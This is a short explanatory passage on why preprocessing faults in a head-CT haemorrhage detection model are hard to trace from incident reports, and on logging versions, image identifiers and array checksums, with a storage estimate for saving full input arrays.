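Suppose a fault causes 100 extra misses, and radiologists catch 95 of them. If staff connect one in five of the remaining misses with the software, the fault leads to a single report. In that report, staff may state only that the software missed a haemorrhage, because the hospital no longer has the array the model received. Searching the database for words such as "orientation" or "rescale" would not find this report.

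Hospitals can make such faults easier to trace by saving the model and library versions, the image identifiers, and a checksum of the final array with every result. If an engineer later processes the same files with the recorded versions and gets a different checksum, the input array is worth checking. Small floating-point differences can also change a checksum, so the engineer then has to compare the result with the developers' reference pipeline. If the hospital saved the complete arrays, the engineer could compare them directly. An array of 192 × 224 × 224 numbers at 32-bit precision takes up about 39 MB, so a hospital that analyses 20,000 head CTs a year would need less than 1 TB of storage per year.
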